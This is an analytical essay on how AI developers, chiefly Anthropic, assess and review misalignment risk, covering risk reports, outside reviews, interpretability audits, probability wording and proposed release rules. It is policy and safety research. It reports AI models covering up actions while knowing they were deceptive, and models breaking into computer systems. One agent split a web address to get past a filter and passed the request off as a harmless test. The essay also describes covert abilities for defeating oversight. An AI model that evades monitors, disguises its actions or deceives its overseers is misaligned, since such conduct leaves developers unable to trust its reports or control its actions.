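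The representations of concealment mentioned earlier were also active during the cover-ups, and Anthropic concluded from this that the model knew it was being deceptive. Interpretability therefore helped the investigators judge intent in episodes they were already examining.

The cover-ups occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, too rarely for a one-day review to find reliably. At a rate of one in 100,000, the team would have needed about 300,000 interactions that resembled real work to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Anthropic adds that its automated auditor struggles to imitate very long work sessions, that keeping the group small limited the variety of tasks, and that the deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures.

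Anthropic calls the review a "coarse go/no-go check" and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions. The description is fair, because the review could have stopped a model that readily agreed to steal its own weights but had little chance of finding rare faults. A clean result should barely have changed Anthropic's estimate of how likely those faults were, so the decision to go ahead depended mostly on its prior beliefs and on its monitoring of later use.

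Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it publicly because its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities could help attackers. The company considered the model its best-aligned so far, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice guide's because they attempt harder climbs. Misaligned actions had become less likely but potentially more harmful. For example, if their probability halves and the resulting loss triples, the expected loss rises by half.

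### How Anthropic breaks down expected harm

Anthropic makes a broader argument in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers its models up to 15 July. These include Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. According to thezvi, who commented on the document section by section, Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards would not prevent. It divides misalignment into three kinds and multiplies three quantities for each:

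probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of harm not prevented

Anthropic rates the parts of this calculation in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Main rating | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

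Pervasive misalignment would appear in many different situations. Anthropic also argues that its list of eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe is sufficient, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

The formula is true by definition, as thezvi points out, so the strength of the argument depends on the ratings. He doubts two of them. If pervasive misalignment is unknown, the developer has already failed to notice it, which is a reason to doubt that safeguards would stop the harm. And a context-dependent fault might appear only when a model has high confidence that it is not being tested, which could make the fault at least as dangerous as a pervasive one.

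Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model would need these abilities to defeat oversight. They include reasoning without writing it down, disguising its actions, and misbehaving only on carefully chosen occasions. Anthropic's evidence is that its models perform poorly on tests of these abilities. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, because a lack of warning signs is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have produced some.

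A conclusion can depend heavily on such a claim. Suppose, for example, that the chance of severe undetected misalignment is 0.1% if the model lacks covert capabilities and 10% if it has them.

| Chance that the model has strong covert capabilities | Overall chance of severe undetected misalignment |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.1% |

In the middle row, more than nine-tenths of the total comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. A developer in that position would gain more from testing covert capabilities than from another audit that assumes the model lacks them. The early tests of Mythos Preview suggest that this claim will become harder to defend as models improve.

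### The weight of internal evidence

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately misaligned models, its review of training processes, and its alignment assessment. It considers the first and last sufficient to make such misalignment "unlikely", and the other two sufficient only to make it "somewhat unlikely". Interpretability supports the alignment assessment. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also drew reassurance from what it called a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models.

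The four reasons are not independent. A model that could hide its aims well could have both left a clean record in earlier use and passed the assessment. Internal evidence could be especially valuable in that case, because it might reveal a problem that the model's behaviour didn't show. But Anthropic treats it as one source of support among several, which seems right while nobody knows how often the tools miss a hidden aim.

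Anthropic also used internal evidence to interpret a suspicious action by Mythos 5. *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an agent that had to extract data from a public web page but was not allowed to use the internet. After the system blocked its first attempt, the agent split the web address into pieces, which got a second request past the filter, and described that request as a harmless connection test. A natural language autoencoder's description of the agent's activations indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

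Because these tools sometimes invent details, the description would be weak evidence on its own. The split address is stronger evidence, since an agent that was only testing the connection would have had little reason to disguise its destination. Together, they make a good case for intent, mostly because of the agent's behaviour.

Before staff used Model 2 widely, Anthropic held another internal review. It first allowed limited use in places with better controls, which thezvi welcomed. But the review was much shorter than one before a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and relied largely on evidence from older versions of the model. thezvi questions allowing internal use before a full review, since internal use may be the most dangerous kind. Anthropic's practical reason is that a full review before any use would be slow and would lack the evidence that use provides.

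### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity break-ins described earlier (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

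thezvi objects that "very low" was never available. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He would himself be inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

One of the break-ins also casts doubt on Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates this incident, the fourth, to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of that model. Anthropic did not find the evidence until August. A developer that bases a rating on the absence of warning signs should therefore state how many transcripts it searched and how it chose them.

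### What the outside reviewers could check

Anthropic asked METR to review the misalignment part of the Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

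In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz summarizes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR had reached a similar verdict on Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that the risk was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak.

Such agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer accepts the developer's argument. The reviewer may think catastrophe is unlikely for another reason, such as that current models still make too many mistakes to carry out a long plan. If the reviewer has seen only what the developer wrote, the agreement also isn't independent evidence about the model, because the reviewer can find bad inferences in the document but not incidents that it leaves out.

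METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different part of the same document, on the danger that AI could greatly accelerate AI research. METR had much more access for this review, including extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Access to the underlying data let METR question whether a threshold had been reached as well as whether the reasoning was sound.

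Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment and published the result. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests. A misaligned reviewer's approval would be weak evidence, but people can check a specific criticism regardless of the reviewer's motives.

### Other developers and the question of a numerical trigger

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an external pilot study of misalignment risks from the agents that companies use internally, which METR conducted for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

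The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks based their requirements on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards before the release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities. An internal advisory group assessed the safeguards, and the company's leaders made the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for a review of the safety case before the public launch of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular use is safe. The framework also called for such reviews for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

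DeepMind had also described a warning level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it could not rule out their undermining human control. As with Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities, the developer first asks whether a model could deceive it and relies less on evidence of whether the model is inclined to. Capability tests are easier to check, but they will stop being reassuring once models can deceive their developers.

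Anthropic's account of the 24-hour review includes no numerical trigger for interpretability evidence, such as a rule to halt if the probe flags more than 2% of high-stakes transcripts. Its policy, as thezvi quotes it, calls for several safeguards, including an alignment assessment "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". This requirement commits the company to using a method without specifying which result would stop a release.

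Anthropic uses numbers to assess capability. Its early warning threshold for automated research is AI doubling the pace of progress. It also tests whether models can diagnose past technical problems at the company, and it thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8%. METR's disagreement about the early warning threshold shows that using a number doesn't prevent disputes, but it does make them more specific.

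Developers have good reason to hesitate over setting a cutoff for interpretability results. Nobody has measured how often interpretability methods err when used to find hidden faults in frontier models, so any cutoff would be partly a guess. But a developer that relies on judgement is guessing too, and outsiders are less likely to notice if its standard changes. A sensible first step would be a cutoff that triggers more tests instead of a halt. A false alarm would then cause a delay of days, and the developer would learn how often results cross the cutoff.

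Even a clear trigger is useful only if the developer keeps to it. Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to change or reinterpret a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic adopted a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on the day staff began using Mythos Preview. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, the critic Nathan Calvin objected that the new version had dropped commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't provide enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility lets a developer correct a badly chosen threshold, but also abandon a good one that has become inconvenient.

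### What the words mean

Anthropic's published ratings of misalignment risk changed little in wording over a year:

| Date | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Models up to 15 July | Low |

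*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, "very low". In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the rating at "very low", so readers could not tell whether the risk had grown by 10% or tenfold.

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described the same problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed attaching a range of probabilities to each term.

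US intelligence agencies later adopted a scale of this kind. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, gives these ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Anthropic has not adopted this scale and probably has lower figures in mind. But an intelligence analyst could read "very unlikely" severe pervasive misalignment as a 5% to 20% chance. In the worked case, with a loss ratio of 20, a developer should halt above 4.8%, so that entire range would call for a halt. If "unlikely" covert capabilities meant a 20% to 45% chance of having them, the chance of severe undetected misalignment in the invented example above would be between 2.1% and 4.6%.

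AI developers would need to adapt the directive's scale, because its lowest band starts at 1%. A developer with a loss ratio of 1,000 has an action threshold of 0.1% and needs to distinguish a 1-in-200 chance from a 1-in-2,000 chance.

Another problem with overall ratings such as "low risk" is that they combine the probability of harm with its size. A reader who thinks a wrong release would be ten times as bad as the developer does can't adjust the rating without knowing both parts. The directive also tells analysts not to state a likelihood and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence. Anthropic's move to "low" partly reflected lower confidence, and readers also needed to know how much its probability estimate had changed.

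### Will anyone act on internal evidence alone?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that interpretability will persuade enough people to take costly action. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), he considers a developer that suspects its model but hasn't caught it doing anything wrong. To withdraw the model, the developer would need people to agree who are sceptical or have an interest in keeping it. They can understand a record of a model trying to copy its own weights, but to accept an alarming reading of its activations, they would have to trust a complicated method that nobody has tested on real cases.

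By Bayes' rule, the committee member who began with a 0.1% probability of misalignment, and would halt above 10%, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 111. A flag from the hypothetical audit has a ratio of 15, which is too low. If the member thinks there is a 50% chance that the audit is worthless and flags 5% of all models at random, the audit's expected sensitivity falls from 75% to 40% and the flag's ratio falls to 8.

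Events in 2026 mostly support Greenblatt. Anthropic raised its risk rating after models broke into real computer systems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that after a wave of misalignment incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. In Anthropic's accounts, internal evidence mainly helped interpret behaviour that had already caused concern.

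But behaviour doesn't always show whether a model should stay in use. Calvin points out that Anthropic told Congress the break-ins were best understood as a result of the faulty configuration, a position it later withdrew. People who want to keep using a model can usually find an innocent explanation for what it did. Internal evidence might help rule out some of these explanations, though it was too weak to do that for the break-ins.

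A more promising reply is to use internal signals to look for behavioural evidence. A probe can select transcripts for people to read, and a suspicious feature can suggest questions for an auditor to ask. If a lead turns out to be false, the auditor loses only the time spent checking it. In AuditBench, activation oracles helped the investigator discover one model's hidden bias. Once auditors have a prompt that reliably brings out the bias, a sceptic can try it without trusting the oracle.

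Relying on behavioural evidence works less well if the behaviour appears only when researchers alter the model's activations. Sceptics could argue that the alteration caused the behaviour, and they would sometimes be right, since such steering made some of the AuditBench models confess to faults they didn't have. The approach also fails if a model behaves well under every test the auditors can devise, because a developer that always waits for behavioural evidence would then release the model.

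How many people need convincing also depends on the action. A few managers can postpone a release for a week to run more tests, and a suspicious interpretability result may be enough to persuade them. Withdrawing a product that millions of people use is much harder. A developer can give interpretability evidence more influence by agreeing in advance how to respond to it. People are more likely to accept a halt under a rule they approved before they knew which model it would affect.

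### What a written rule should fix in advance

Doctors faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when new tests made it possible to screen large numbers of apparently healthy people. In *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), written for the World Health Organization, James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out ten criteria for deciding when screening was worthwhile. Several of these require plans for what happens after the test, including an accepted treatment, the facilities to provide it, and an agreed policy on whom to treat.

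| Wilson and Jungner's criterion | Counterpart in a release rule |
|---|---|
| A suitable test | A named audit with estimated error rates |
| An agreed policy on whom to treat | An action threshold |
| An accepted treatment | An action for each possible result |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment | Staff, time and computing power for follow-up |
| Screening as a continuing process | Dates and events that require a new audit |

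Alignment audits don't yet meet all ten of Wilson and Jungner's criteria. One requires doctors to understand how a disease develops from its hidden stage, and nobody understands this for misalignment. By these standards, an audit is closer to an experimental screening programme than an established one. The rule is still worth having, but developers have reason to write it cautiously and revise it between releases.

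The rule should first specify the tests and the version of the model the auditors will examine. If the final version differs from the audited one, the developer should have to justify relying on the earlier result. The developer should also record its prior, its loss ratio, and the error rate it assumes for each kind of fault, with a range for each number. It can then calculate the action threshold before anyone has a result to defend.

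In the worked case, which uses invented numbers, the rule might be that the developer releases the model if the probability of misalignment is below 4.8%. If the audit flagged the model, the developer would stop both public release and internal use in autonomous coding tools. It could then run two more audits that it had named in advance and had reason to believe were independent. It would release the model only if both audits cleared it, since a single clearance would leave the probability above the threshold.

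A release decision should stay open to revision, so the developer should repeat the audit when it retrains the model, gives it new powers or offers it to many more people, and after any serious incident. The rule should also require searching past transcripts by a stated method, because the January break-in went undiscovered for months.

Decision-makers also have to understand the evidence. The leaders who approved internal use of Mythos Preview worked from a single recommendation, and most of the doctors in the surveys described earlier misread much simpler results. A developer could test its decision-makers before the audit by giving them a few invented results and asking what probability each implies, what they would do, and which assumption their answer depends on most. If they believe that a flag from an audit with 75% sensitivity means a 75% chance of misalignment, the developer can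 correct the mistake before it affects a real decision.

The rule should name the person who decides and someone outside the product team who can stop a release. Anyone who departs from the rule should have to give written reasons to an outside reviewer with access to the underlying data. The reviewer should be involved automatically rather than on request. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an external review of the August Risk Report but, according to thezvi, had not done so.
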